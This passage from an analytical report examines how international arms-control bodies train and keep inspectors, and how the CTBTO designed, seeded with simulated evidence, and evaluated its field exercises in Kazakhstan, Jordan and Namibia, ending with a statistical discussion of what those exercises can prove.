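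By June 2025, 191 people from 75 states had completed the traineeship, an average of between four and five a year. The 2024 group had eight members, half of them women, from eight countries: four in Africa, including Namibia, two in the Middle East and two in Southeast Asia. The agency does not report how many trainees later became inspectors, so the program's effect on the inspectorate is unclear. In 2024, the agency also launched TechTrack, which aims to create up to 20 junior posts with extra money from states. These posts could give former trainees the experience they lack.

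### Seven years at the IAEA

Most of the agency's professional staff can stay for no more than seven years. This limit is often called "the seven-year rule", although according to VCDNP no formal rule exists. A new employee gets a contract for two or three years, which the agency can extend by a year or two at a time if the person performs well. In practice, the agency used to exempt inspectors because they are expensive to recruit and train and it valued their institutional memory. It began applying the limit to them only in the decade or so before 2019.

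Trevor Findlay, who studied the agency in 2012, linked the policy to appeals made to the International Labour Organization in the 1990s by employees whose contracts the agency had not extended. In several cases, the organization found that after about seven years of regular extensions, employees could reasonably expect another, even though their contracts said otherwise.

Another argument for a limit, which VCDNP mentions, is that some staff "retire in place" and block the promotion or hiring of others. Regular departures also let an organization hire people with newer skills and from more countries. But inspectors take years to become good at their job, and the nuclear industry has fewer and fewer people with operating experience to replace them. VCDNP also worries that rotation makes it harder to keep inspectors independent of national interests. It does not explain why, but an inspector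 who will soon need a job at home may not want to upset the government there.

Short contracts also waste training. Six months of classes takes up a sixth of a three-year contract, compared with a fourteenth of a seven-year career. Under the 2001 curriculum, the courses on complicated facilities came another year or two after those classes, so an inspector who left after three years would have been fully trained for about one year.

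Critics have suggested that the agency extend contracts on the basis of performance alone, but VCDNP notes that the agency's managers tend not to document good or poor performance. Critics have also suggested letting inspectors take sabbaticals, or moving them to other jobs within the agency, instead of dismissing them. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the safeguards department, proposed a more radical change in a 2010 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. New staff could choose an open-ended contract after a year on probation, and the agency could end it at any time with proper notice.

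The agency has kept its seven-year limit, which its 2025 vacancy notice still mentions. It also moves inspectors between divisions to broaden their experience and keep them impartial. Its 2026 notice for a training officer refers to employees with long-term contracts, so the limit has exceptions. Class sizes suggest there may be quite a few. The agency had about 250 inspectors in 2010, and if each had to leave after seven years, it would need about 36 new ones a year. Two classes of 11 would supply only 22. Unless the inspectorate has shrunk or many recruits skip the introductory course, some inspectors must be staying longer than seven years.

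### Buying back experience at the chemical weapons body

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also has a seven-year limit and calls itself a "non-career organisation". Its inspectors regularly visit chemical plants, but they must also be ready for a challenge inspection, which no state has requested since the treaty took effect in 1997. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) shows that they train for this separately from their routine work. In May 2025, 13 inspectors went to Slovakia to practice reconnaissance, sampling and keeping track of samples with real chemical warfare agents present. Others took courses in interviewing and diplomatic negotiation, and some specialists had to renew their certificates to remain operational. A permanent inspectorate therefore has much the same problem as the CTBTO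 in preparing for its rarest task, although its staff are at least available to train.

In 2023, 35 OPCW inspectors, 21 of them team leaders, reached the seven-year limit on their service, according to OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). The timing was bad because junior inspectors had had fewer chances to gain experience during the pandemic. States have responded with three exceptions to the limit.

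| Exception | Who can stay or return | For how long | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehiring of inspectors, renewed in 2024 | Former inspectors, if no other qualified candidate is available | Up to 3 years, once | 20 percent of inspector posts |
| Extensions, from 2023 | Current staff | 1 year at a time, up to 3 times | 10 people |
| Wider rehiring, from 2025 | Former staff, normally after a break of at least 3 years | Another 7 years, once | 20 posts |

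The first exception goes back to 2014, and states have renewed it four times. They ask the organization to have returning inspectors teach others, for instance by mentoring and contributing to technical databases. The second and third exceptions followed a longer debate. In *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy*, Gordon and Ward Neiman (2023) describe five meetings they chaired as the ambassadors of New Zealand and Panama. Most delegations supported modest changes, but some objected to rehiring former staff because it could further disadvantage regions with few people in the organization. A returning expert takes a post that could have gone to a newcomer from one of those regions. States therefore agreed only on extensions at first.

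In March 2025, states accepted wider rehiring after all. OPCW (2025) requires the director-general to consider geographical balance when rehiring and to report on it every year. Former employees must compete with other candidates and can return under the scheme only once. States will review the scheme in 2027.

The OPCW secretariat reported in July 2025 that rehired inspectors had noticeably improved its work, mainly by sharing what they knew. It gave no figures, and it had reason to favor a policy that gave it more freedom in hiring. It also said the seven-year limit still made it difficult to keep the right mix of specialists and to train new inspectors. Rehiring experienced inspectors does not give their successors more time to gain the same experience.

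## How a field exercise is designed and its evidence planted

For each integrated field exercise, a group of experts writes a secret scenario and then plants the clues in a real landscape. The three exercises so far are IFE08, IFE14 and IFE26.

| | IFE08 | IFE14 | IFE26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan | Mountains beside the Dead Sea, Jordan | Desert and mining country in the Erongo Region, Namibia |
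| Dates | 1–25 September 2008 | 3 November–9 December 2014 | 10 October–20 November 2026 |
| Inspection area | 1,000 km² | 1,000 km² | About 900 km² |
| People | Nearly 200 | Over 250 | About 250 |
| Equipment | 50 tonnes | 150 tonnes | About 150 tonnes |
| Techniques, out of 17 | 8 | 15 | 14 fully available, according to a 2025 plan |
| Cost | $6 million, plus contributions | $10 million, plus $10 million in contributions | N$150 million |
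| Secret answer | Compliance (an earthquake) | Violation (an underground nuclear explosion) | Not public by mid-November 2026 |

Sources disagree on some of these figures. Arms Control Today counts 10 techniques for 2008, while four research fellows count eight in a collection published by CTBTO (2026). Two borderline cases in the review by Summers and Bramnik probably explain the difference. Inspectors did only part of the electrical conductivity work, and they only demonstrated an argon-37 detector. The table leaves out both techniques.

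The fellows put the cost of the 2014 exercise at $10.3 million, which is close to what the organization spent. Mackby (2015), in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*, reports another $10 million in money and in-kind help from the European Union and 10 countries. The total of about $20 million better reflects what such an exercise costs. But only the organization's own spending can be compared with 2008, because the equipment that eight states lent or gave that year has no stated value.

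Headcounts for the exercise in Jordan range from 200 to over 250. The higher figure comes from Labak, Sussman and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques*. Several of them helped run the exercise, and their count may include people who were working in Austria at the same time.

The area and cost of the Namibia exercise come from Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026). The cost is roughly $8–9 million at 2024 and 2025 exchange rates. The dates are the ones the organization gave Xinhua. Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) gives a start date of 5 October, perhaps because it includes some of the preparations.

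### Inventing a nuclear test in Jordan

Nobody has ever tested a nuclear weapon in Jordan, so the scenario's writers had to supply all the evidence of a test. They formed a task force in November 2012, two years before the exercise, led by Ward Hawkins of Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to Mackby, its members came from China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and several had worked on nuclear testing for many years. Global Issues' *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that the preparations as a whole took four years.

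Gordon MacLeod, the CTBTO official who managed the exercise, said the planners first asked what the monitoring network would detect from a nuclear test and then set up conditions on the ground to match. They chose a scenario with an underground explosion of 0.5 to 2 kilotons, according to *Radionuclide observables during the Integrated Field Exercise of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. In the scenario, the network records a magnitude 4 tremor in the imaginary country of Maridia early on 28 October and then detects xenon-133. Maridia's neighbor Alluvia detects the same gas at its own station and requests an inspection.

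The task force studied 150 possible locations on maps and aerial photographs to find the best place to test 15 techniques. Hawkins also wanted the clues to follow a logical order, so that inspectors could narrow their search. Inspectors start by surveying the whole area from the air, so they would probably never find a buried pipe unless something visible first led them to it. The story also had to hold the attention of 40 specialists for weeks. MacLeod said in Physics Today's *The search for an underground nuclear test* (2015) that it had to stand up to every technique they might use on it.

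| What a real test would produce | What the planners used instead |
|---|---|
| The main tremor | A modeled seismic event, given to the inspectors as data |
| Further tremors | Three chemical explosions, using buried explosives |
| An underground cavity | False data from the control team |
| Shafts and cables | Buried borehole casings, pipes and cables |
| Disturbed ground | Freshly exposed surfaces and imported material |
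| Iodine-131 | Sealed radioactive sources |
| Xenon and argon | The real radioactive gases, added to samples |

The most realistic radioactive evidence would also have been the most hazardous. *Development and Implementation of Simulated Radionuclide Debris* (Bowyer, 2015) describes an option to produce the debris of an explosion in a reactor and place it on and below the ground, where inspectors could have dug up contaminated soil. The planners wanted something safer and cheaper that would still challenge the inspectors, so they chose sealed sources and contained gases. A radiation detector responds to a sealed source much as it does to contaminated soil, but a soil sample taken beside the source is not contaminated.

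For the gases, inspectors in Jordan pumped real air out of the ground and took it back to their base. There, a member of the control team inserted a tube of radioactive xenon between the sample and the analyzer, according to *The BUE24 Radionuclides Scenario and Updates Needed Before IFE*, by Aldener, Auer and colleagues. The amounts were tiny. *Development of a mobile radioxenon processing system for on-site inspections* (2016) reports that one system at the exercise measured at most 0.54 becquerels of xenon-133 per cubic meter of soil gas, or about one radioactive decay every two seconds in each cubic meter.

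The right mixture of gases depended on how much time had passed since the imaginary explosion. Xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity every 5.24 days and argon-37 every 35 days. Equipment for sampling gas deeper in the soil reached the main suspected sites on 26 November, 29 days after the imaginary explosion. By then, only about 2 percent of the original xenon-133 would have remained, but more than half of the argon-37. If the control team had added the gases in the wrong proportions, a careful specialist might have concluded that the explosion happened on a different day or not at all.

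This method stopped working when the organization acquired its own xenon analyzer. In trials before the 2024 build-up exercise in Hungary, the new machine did not detect xenon added this way, perhaps because it did not process the first part of each sample. The control team therefore injected the gas directly into the detector, but still used the trumpet in front of the inspectors. The machine could also hold up to six samples and start them at preset times, so the team might have had to add gas in the middle of the night. To avoid that, they asked the inspectors to queue their samples in a particular order, which could have revealed which ones mattered.

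### Innocent explanations

A real government accused of a secret test would offer its own explanation of the evidence, so Maridia had one for each of the main clues. It said the tremor was an earthquake in a region where three tectonic plates meet, and produced a map of fault lines as support. It attributed the xenon in the air to a plant southwest of the country that made medical isotopes from 20 to 31 October. When inspectors found iodine-131 in a quarry, Maridia blamed a spill from a groundwater study. The argon-37 also had a possible natural cause, since high levels might be expected in a limestone quarry.

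Inspectors therefore had to work out whether the explanations could all be true together, because detecting a single suspicious substance would not settle the question. Physics Today notes that the decay of the spilled iodine could have produced only one of the two xenon isotopes at the quarry. The planners may have left this gap on purpose, since inspectors could not have told a violation from an accident if the explanations had accounted for all the evidence.

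The 2008 scenario used the same approach. *Despatch from the CTBT On-site Inspection in Arcania* (Johnson, 2008) describes how the imaginary state of Arcania blamed the tremor on a shallow earthquake some 20 kilometers from the tremor's estimated position. Its neighbor Fiducia had reported more military activity near the site and traces of cesium-137. Arcania also had military secrets to protect whether or not it had tested a weapon, so its refusal to show something did not prove guilt.

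### The people who run the exercise

Inspectors are a minority of the people in an exercise. Summers and Bramnik's *On-Site Inspection Build-Up Exercise in 2024 (BUE24)* lists the members of each team in Hungary, accounting for 150 of the 157 participants. CTBTO's *Build-Up Exercise 2024* describes what most of the teams did.

| Team | Job | People |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection team | Searches the area and reports its findings | 41 |
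| Inspected state | Protects the state's rights and negotiates with the inspectors | 19 |
| Control team | Writes the scenario and keeps the play within it | 12 |
| Evaluation team | Watches how well the techniques and procedures work | 13 |
| Management team | Handles logistics and keeps the players in character | 20 |
| Support center in Vienna | Helps the inspectors from headquarters | 45 |

In Jordan, each group that went into the field included people from five of these teams. Inspectors wore light blue, the Maridia team red, the control team bright blue, evaluators green and managers black.

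Labak (2025) argues in *A realistic Inspected State Party as a required OSI integrated exercise participant* that the team playing the inspected state keeps the exercise realistic by defending the state's sovereign rights, and that it also lets governments see what they might have to provide during a real inspection. Maridia's team had only about 25 people, fewer than a real government would have used, so many of them had several jobs. Mackby reports that only the control team knew the scenario in advance, so the Maridian player who kept telling the inspectors they would find nothing because the country was innocent may not have known whether that was true.

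The control team steers the exercise with "injects", which are events or information it introduces during play, such as xenon added to a sample. In Hungary, the control team also used injects to involve the organization's senior managers in decisions. The planners of the Namibian exercise drew up a timeline of what the inspectors would probably do and prepared injects to "expedite, disturb or otherwise steer" them.

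Some steering is hard to avoid because exercises are shorter than real inspections. The organizers in Jordan compressed the 25-day first phase into 10 days. In Kazakhstan, the whole inspection lasted 23 days, with field work on only 17. If inspectors spent those days searching the wrong hill, they would never use some of the equipment shipped there, and the evaluators would learn nothing about it.

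But each time the control team helps the inspectors, it takes a decision away from them. In Hungary, the task force selected the search zones in advance, within an area of about 300 square kilometers. Success in those zones is therefore weak evidence that the inspectors could have found the right places on their own.

The control team also assesses whether inspectors react to surprises as expected, so it judges responses to a scenario that it wrote. The separate evaluation team partly makes up for this. In Hungary, 11 of its 13 members came from outside the organization.

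### Real explosions, invented samples

Kazakhstan, unlike Jordan, had the remains of real nuclear explosions. The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, 340 of them underground, and about 30 of the old boreholes were inside the inspection area. Arms Control Today reports that inspectors' instruments detected underground anomalies from real tests, some more than 20 years old. Detecting these anomalies is stronger evidence that the techniques work than finding a planted pipe, because planners can only assume that a buried pipe resembles what a test leaves behind.

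The scenario's writers added about a dozen suspicious features to the site, including an orange trailer and tent, a patch of scraped ground and a new-looking concrete platform over a borehole. Inspectors had to distinguish these from what decades of real testing had left there.

Using a real test site also had disadvantages. For safety, inspectors could spend no more than six hours a day in the field and had to go through decontamination afterwards. Their Kazakh hosts, possibly backed by the site's former operators in Russia, did not let them take soil samples, perhaps partly because old debris can contain information about a weapon's design. Inspectors could collect air samples but could not have them analyzed, so the control team invented the results.

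The organizers had trouble making the real and invented data agree. The inspectors' own detectors measured the site's real contamination, so an invented laboratory result had to be plausible given the contamination at that place on that day. The inspectors' seismometers also picked up real events, including several small explosions on 10 and 11 September that local people had apparently set off at the edge of the area. Somebody then had to decide whether to treat those explosions as part of the scenario in the fictional country of Arcania.

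If two measurements disagree in an exercise like this, inspectors cannot tell whether they have found a clue or a mistake by the control team. They might dismiss a real clue as a mistake, which would be a bad habit to take into a real inspection. The false cavity in Jordan carried a similar risk, because one set of data could show a hole that a gravity survey of the same spot did not, unless the control team altered both.

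The secret answer in 2008 was also controversial. Arcania had been preparing a nuclear test when an ordinary earthquake struck, but it had not broken the treaty, which does not cover preparations. Wang Jun, who led the inspection team, called the scenario "very dubious". The organizers had told his team to look for signs of an explosion, and most nuclear-armed states still maintain test sites where inspectors might see similar equipment. John Walker, a British expert who played the head of Arcania's delegation, replied that a real inspection might well have nothing to find, but the team would still have to examine every suspicious feature.

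Walker was right that inspectors need practice with innocent countries, but a scenario with no explosion is a poor test of much of the equipment because the laboratory has nothing to detect. According to Mackby, some participants found the 2014 scenario more plausible and technically credible than the 2008 one.

### Drilling

The two earlier exercises left out drilling, and Summers and Bramnik listed it only as a concept for Namibia. Arms Control Today puts the cost of a single hole at several million dollars, which would have used up much of the $6 million budget for the Kazakhstan exercise. The research fellows do not consider the omission a drawback, because inspectors would drill only as a last resort.

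Field exercises give too little weight to drilling. Gregor Malich, who led the inspection team in Jordan, told Physics Today that if an explosion is perfectly contained, inspectors might find no radioactive trace unless they drill hundreds of meters into the cavity. Drilling could therefore be decisive if a government had hidden its test effectively, but inspectors have not practiced it in a full exercise.

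More money alone would not solve this. Jordan had no radioactive cavity to drill into. Semipalatinsk had some, but the hosts there refused to allow even soil samples, so they were very unlikely to let inspectors drill into the remains of a bomb test.

Inspectors began testing resonance seismometry, the other missing technique, in Hungary in 2024, but the organization still could not process the data when it was planning the exercise in Namibia.

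### Planting evidence in Namibia

When Sri Lanka withdrew as host, citing domestic priorities, the planners had to move an exercise designed for the tropics to a desert. They had already worked out most of the general story, but the task force did not visit Namibia to choose sites until October 2025, a year before the exercise. In Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview published during the exercise, Robert Floyd said international experts had written the scenario and placed physical evidence on the ground. Some participants represented the states requesting the inspection.

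Some of the realism came from the landscape itself. The inspection area extended from the Khan River and the Khan Mine to the Rössing Mine and the Valencia project, and some of its soil is naturally rich in uranium, so inspectors would have to distinguish natural radiation from signs of a nuclear test.

Aldener and colleagues planned a more convincing way to add xenon. A member of the control team would join each mission to collect soil gas, carrying a syringe and coded bottles. As the inspectors pumped their sample into a scuba tank, the controller would inject either radioactive xenon or ordinary "blank" air. The inspectors would see an injection either way, so they could not tell by watching whether xenon had been added. Any xenon would also be in the sample from the start, so transporting and analyzing the sample would be more realistic than in Jordan.

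It is unclear whether the control team carried out this plan. A few days before the exercise, Namib Times told residents that it would involve artificially generated data and no nuclear material, radiation or explosives. Floyd told Kommersant only that it used no nuclear material, a term that normally refers to substances such as uranium and plutonium. The xenon plan is compatible with his statement but contradicts the newspaper's, unless the newspaper ignored very small amounts of radiation. If the organizers used no explosives, they must have supplied any tremors from the scenario as data. That would have been safer and easier to explain to residents than the buried charges in Jordan, but a weaker test of the inspectors' seismometers.

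Secrecy is also difficult because inspectors can guess whether a scenario includes a violation. Four of the five scenarios used across the 1998 tabletop exercise and the exercises of 2008, 2014 and 2024 involved a nuclear test, so an inspector who always assumed a violation would usually have been right. Organizers have a good reason to prefer violations, since an explosion lets inspectors find something with most of their instruments. Organizers could prepare scenarios with and without a violation and choose one at random, but they would have to pay for evidence they might never use.

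## What the teams found and missed, and how they were judged

The inspectors in Jordan found the site of the imaginary explosion, although some overlooked obvious clues on the way. In Kazakhstan, where the scenario had no explosion, inspectors found most of the planted features but could not interpret them. It is hard to tell from either result how a real inspection would go, because the organization has held only three integrated exercises in 18 years and has largely judged them itself.

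### Jordan: from 1,000 square kilometers to a quarry

The team in Jordan had to narrow its search from 1,000 square kilometers to a few patches, each about the size of a soccer field, the scale at which its more sophisticated equipment is useful. Mackby, a technical observer at the exercise, describes how the inspectors used the results from each method to decide where to try the next one.

The inspectors had studied satellite images and archives before they arrived. They flew over the whole area in helicopters with handheld cameras, looking for fresh landslides, scraped earth, new roads and roads that led nowhere. On the ground, they hurried to set up 18 stations to detect aftershocks. Later flights carried radiation detectors and cameras that record light invisible to the human eye.

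Inspectors outlined each suspicious place on the map and called the outline a polygon. They had 29 polygons by 20 November, after ten days of searching. Their preliminary report two days later listed 137 missions, about 14 a day, including sampling and laboratory work at the base. On 35 of these missions, they examined the polygons from the ground.

By then the seismic stations had recorded four local events. The inspectors identified one as an explosion and thought at least one other might be an aftershock. The explosion may have been one of the three chemical charges the planners used to create seismic signals. If so, the inspectors correctly identified a signal that a less skilled team might have mistaken for the aftershock of a nuclear test.

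The team dropped most of the southern polygons after another overflight, more ground visits and updated information from Vienna about the tremor's position. It concentrated on two others, numbers 18 and 29. At polygon 18, a short dirt road ended at newly laid stones and a locked, grated door in a hillside. The inspectors suspected a tunnel, so they sucked air from behind the door through a tube and took it to the laboratory. Later they measured gravity point by point on the hill above, because gravity is slightly weaker above a hollow space.

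Polygon 29 was an old quarry. Wires came out of a pipe that stuck up from the ground, nearby buildings had cracks, and somebody had recently plowed the land next to the site. Satellite photos showed that the road had improved since September. Each clue could have had an innocent explanation. Earthquakes also crack buildings, and people repair roads for many reasons.

On 26 November, after several days of delay by the Maridian hosts, inspectors brought in machines that can make holes about five meters deep. They put tubes into the holes at the quarry and let air from the soil collect overnight in a balloon. The base had the world's only portable laboratory for argon, and its staff analyzed three to five samples a day. By 2 December they had detected xenon several times. They eventually found two forms of radioactive xenon, as well as argon-37, in gas from the quarry. One expert told Mackby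 that the amounts could count as strong evidence of a nuclear explosion.

Gregor Malich, the team's leader, said in CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014) that geophysical methods also revealed signs of a recent underground explosion at the same place. The team found the radioactive traces in only one limited area, so the door in the hillside may have been a decoy.

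The inspectors chose the right place to sample, and their laboratory recognized the gases. But the control team had added those gases to the samples, so the exercise skipped the step in which the gases rise through hundreds of meters of rock. The planners also seem to have had a timetable in mind, since Ward Hawkins, who led the group that wrote the scenario, said on 24 November that the inspectors were more or less where they should be.

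### What the inspectors in Jordan missed

Exercises have an advantage over real inspections because someone knows what there was to find. Experts who watched the search told Mackby that some inspectors had missed obvious signs and that the team should have taken more samples. The team also took longer than expected to find the iodine-131 at the quarry. Such a delay would matter after a real test because iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity in about eight days. Neither Mackby nor the organization's closing statement gives the number of planted features or the share that the inspectors found.

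Poor planning wasted some of the team's time. The inspection area stretched from the shore of the Dead Sea, 420 meters below sea level, to mountains more than 1,850 meters high, and inspectors underestimated how long it would take to reach some sites. They also had to negotiate with herders and landowners before they could install equipment. If they had studied their data more closely beforehand, they might have realized that some places were unsuitable for a nuclear test and avoided going there.

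Some equipment also failed. A high-resolution camera malfunctioned on the first overflight, some radiation detectors did not work properly, and trouble with other equipment delayed later flights. The experts suspected that staff had not run the equipment often enough while it was in storage. Rodents chewed through cables almost every day and caused some loss of data, a problem that a tabletop exercise would not have revealed.

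The team also collected information faster than people could use it. Peter Sankey, a British scientist who helped write the scenario, wanted the data uploaded and processed faster. Four research fellows report in the collection published by CTBTO that the leader of the Maridian team also found it hard to keep up with the data. The head of the control team thought the inspectors would have benefited from more build-up exercises, although the organization had held three in the previous two years.

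The exercise's compressed schedule, which had the inspectors working 12 to 14 hours a day, may have caused some of these problems. With more time, they would probably have taken more samples, and a misjudged drive would have mattered less. More time would not have repaired the camera, though, and the inspectors might still have overlooked an obvious sign.

### Kazakhstan: clues that did not fit together

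In Kazakhstan in 2008, the inspectors had trouble before they started searching. Their base on the steppe was at least four hours' drive from the nearest town. Wind, rain and icy temperatures slowed its construction and delayed the first overflight by several days. Arms Control Today reports that impurities in the local diesel repeatedly stopped the modern, computer-controlled generators, though not the rugged Kazakh ones, and that life in the camp came to a halt whenever the power failed.

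The seismic equipment worked much better. The team set up 28 mini-arrays, small groups of sensors that work together. Wang Jun, the team's leader, estimated that they covered 80 to 90 percent of the inspection area. They could detect and locate blasts equivalent to a few kilograms of dynamite, but they did not lead the inspectors to the source of the tremor that had started the inspection.

The progress report of 12 September listed several suspicious sights, including trucks and trailers near a borehole where nobody seemed to be building anything. The inspectors could not tell whether these were related. They gave priority to three areas but refused to rule out certain others, which annoyed Arcanian officials.

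After a long dispute over access, Arcania let Wang look at the orange trailer and tent from a distance on 21 September, the next-to-last day of inspection activities. Wang asked for an environmental sample, and the head of the Arcanian delegation collected the soil himself. The tent covered the borehole for the nuclear test that Arcania was secretly preparing, the trailer was for the instruments, and a cable trench ran between them. The inspectors had noticed the trailer and tent but had not learned what they were for.

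Wang was confident that his team would have found radioactive evidence of a test if there had been any. The exercise gives little support for this, because there was none to find. More convincingly, the inspectors' radiation surveys agreed with measurements from just before the exercise, and their magnetic mapping from the air gave very good results over the sites of real Soviet tests. In *On-Site inspections as a tool for nuclear explosion monitoring*, Arndt, Gaya-Pique and colleagues (2009) considered the data valuable for a future database on the traces of nuclear explosions.

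### Namibia: no published verdict yet

The CTBTO does not appear to have published results or an evaluation of the Namibian exercise, which was due to end on 20 November 2026. Press coverage during the exercise was mostly about its size and purpose. According to Hartman, inspectors had begun searching for the planted sites by 16 October. Kommersant reported that more than 60 countries were represented, compared with Mackby's count of 44 for Jordan. Namib Times reported that the organization also expected about 80 diplomats, officials and experts, some of whom would watch demonstrations in the field in late October.

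An evaluation would probably not have appeared within two weeks, since the organization allowed itself a year to analyze the lessons from the exercise in Jordan. Xinhua reported that external evaluators also took part in Namibia, so they should eventually be able to tell whether the inspectors handled their data faster and whether the instruments worked. They may learn less about living in the wilderness, because the base was in the coastal town of Swakopmund.

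### Who decides whether an exercise went well

The organization asks both outsiders and participants to judge an exercise. In 2008, the evaluation team consisted of 10 outside experts and some of the organization's own staff. In Jordan, evaluators went out with the inspectors each day. Mackby describes what was supposed to happen next:

1. Participants would meet near Tel Aviv in April 2015 and in Vienna in June to discuss the equipment, the procedures and the management of the exercise.
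2. They would also go through the observations of the external evaluators.
3. The organization would combine all this into an action plan by the end of 2015, listing achievements, progress since 2008 and abilities that needed more work.
4. The member states would decide whether to approve the plan's recommendations.

Staff can first test a fix in a course or a build-up exercise, but they cannot test it in a complete inspection until the organization holds another integrated exercise.

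States also use the results to improve the rules. By 2005, their draft manual for inspections had grown to 766 pages, with many points still in dispute, so the inspectors in Kazakhstan worked with a 174-page test version. They soon found gaps in it. For example, they could not agree with their hosts on whether the inspected state may comment on the progress report before it goes to Vienna. The working group of member states drafting the manual was also to receive the evaluators' findings.

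This process is good at collecting complaints, but the people involved are not very independent. John Walker, who led the evaluation team in Jordan, was apparently the same British expert who had played the leader of Arcania's delegation in 2008. In his preliminary verdict, he called the exercise successful "on its own terms" and better than the one in Kazakhstan and the three build-up exercises "that we've run". His "we" suggests he was involved in the earlier exercises, so he would know where to look for problems but may also have wanted the latest one to succeed.

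Technical publications have a similar weakness. In their 2016 abstract, Labak and colleagues promise to show how the preparation and conduct of the exercise in Jordan met its technical goals. They include the leader of the inspection team, the manager of the exercise and one of the scenario's writers.

The organization's leaders drew conclusions from the exercise before the evaluation. In the closing statement, four months before the first review workshop, Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said the exercise had shown that it was "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion. He also said the organization had mastered all the components of verification, although the inspectors had not practiced drilling.

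Foreign observers can partly check such enthusiasm, especially if their governments are wary of inspections. Seven countries, including China, Iran and Israel, sent observers to Kazakhstan. In Jordan, a former Iranian diplomat was "amazed by the level of maturity" of the inspection system. His praise has some value because he came from outside the organization, but an observer sees only part of an exercise and usually does not know what the inspectors have overlooked.

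### Which faults returned

Some of the problems of 2008 were gone by 2014, while others came back in a different form.

| Problem in Kazakhstan | What happened in Jordan | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Generators failed and the camp lost power | New air-freight containers let people use generators and other equipment without unpacking them | The base was in a parking lot and participants slept in a nearby hotel |
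| Inspectors could not connect the clues or narrow the search enough | They went from 29 areas to two, and then found the right one | The planners had arranged the clues in a logical order |
| Some equipment arrived just before the exercise, so inspectors had to use unfamiliar instruments | A camera and some radiation detectors malfunctioned | The failures may have had different causes |
| Inspectors lost time because there were almost no roads | They underestimated how long it would take to reach sites | The terrain was different |

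The research fellows consider the logistical problems solved and credit the new containers. The organization did improve its logistics, but it tested the improvements in a much easier place. A hotel has its own electricity, and a driver near the Dead Sea can probably buy decent diesel. To find out whether the camp would work on the steppe, the organization would have to test it somewhere equally remote.

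The search itself improved more clearly. The 2014 team in Jordan ruled out unpromising areas, which the 2008 team in Kazakhstan had been reluctant to do. It also had nearly twice as many techniques, including the gas measurements that proved decisive. But the clues in Jordan pointed to an explosion, while those in Kazakhstan pointed to a half-finished test site that the inspectors had no instructions to look for. The 2008 team might have done just as well in Jordan with the 2014 team's equipment.

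Unreliable equipment is the most worrying repeated problem, because regular practice should prevent much of it. The three build-up exercises evidently had not been enough to do so. Namibia was the first chance to see whether the newer practice sessions at Seibersdorf help in a complete inspection.

### How many exercises would prove that inspections work

A government might want to know the miss rate, which is how often inspectors would fail to find a real test. Each exercise with a hidden explosion is one trial, in which the inspectors either find convincing evidence or miss it.

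If the true miss rate is 10 percent, the probability that the inspectors succeed in *n* independent trials in a row is 0.9ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate above 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, this probability has to fall below 0.05. It is about 0.052 after 28 successes and about 0.047 after 29, so a government would need to see 29 successful trials without a miss.

| Independent trials without a miss | Miss rates ruled out with 95 percent confidence |
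|---|---|
| 1 | Above 95 percent |
| 2 | Above 78 percent |
| 3 | Above 63 percent |
| 10 | Above 26 percent |
| 29 | Above 10 percent |
| 59 | Above 5 percent |

The CTBTO has held three integrated exercises. The one in Kazakhstan does not count as a test of detection because there was no explosion to find, and the scenario for the one in Namibia is still secret. That leaves one success, in Jordan, which would not be very surprising even if inspectors missed most real tests. The exercises were nine years apart on average between 2008 and 2026. At that pace, 29 exercises would take about 250 years, and if each cost roughly $20 million, as Jordan did, the total would be almost $600 million.

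The evidence on false alarms also comes from a single trial. The team in Kazakhstan did not report evidence of an explosion where there had been none. To rule out a false alarm rate above 10 percent, the organization would have to hold another 29 exercises where no explosion had taken place, all without a false alarm.

Each exercise has many planted clues, but counting them still leaves the miss rate uncertain. In Kazakhstan, the inspectors identified most of about a dozen. Even if they had found 11 out of 12, the miss rate could still be as high as about a third at the same level of confidence. The clues are also not independent, because one team searched for all of them in the same weather, and a team that never visits a valley misses every clue in it.

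Whole exercises are not fully independent either. They share equipment, manuals, instructors and some of the inspectors, so a flaw in the training could affect all of them. The result also depends on what the planners choose to hide. A government planning a secret test would try to make it harder to find than the simulated one in Jordan, perhaps by burying it so well that no gas escapes. Inspectors would learn very little about that case even from 29 successes in scenarios like Jordan's.

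The organization could learn more from testing single steps of an inspection. A laboratory that handles three to five samples a day could analyze 29 samples in six to ten days, without being told which contained xenon. Specialists could search old seismic recordings for small explosions as often as the laboratory is tested. Such tests are cheap and produce real error rates.

But an inspection combines many steps. If it depended on five, and each failed independently 2 percent of the time, the whole inspection would fail almost 10 percent of the time. Showing that a single step fails no more than 2 percent of the time would take 149 trials without a miss. However, inspectors can sometimes make up for a mistake. In Jordan, they were slow to find the iodine but went on to detect xenon and argon. Tests of single steps cannot measure how often a team would recover like this.

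### Looking for faults

The organizers could reply that they are not trying to measure a miss rate. When CTBTO announced the exercise in Namibia, Oleg Rozhkov, who heads its inspection division, said it would review and demonstrate current abilities and "highlight areas for improvement". A few exercises can be enough to find faults. One power failure showed that the generators could not cope with Kazakh diesel, which was reason enough to look for better ones without knowing how often they would fail.

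The arithmetic supports this reply, at least for common faults. A problem that occurs in half of all deployments has an almost 88 percent chance of appearing at least once in three exercises, while one that occurs in 1 deployment out of 20 has only a 14 percent chance. The organization is therefore likely to find the faults that would affect most inspections, but it will probably discover many of the rarer ones only during a real inspection.

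The reply does not cover Zerbo's claim that hiding a nuclear explosion is hopeless. That claim depends on how often inspectors would miss an explosion, which one successful exercise cannot establish. The organization has a reason to sound confident, since it also wants inspections to deter cheating. But sceptical governments can see that one success is not enough evidence, and they might find a published list of faults and repairs more persuasive.

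## How exercises rehearse disputes over access and secrets

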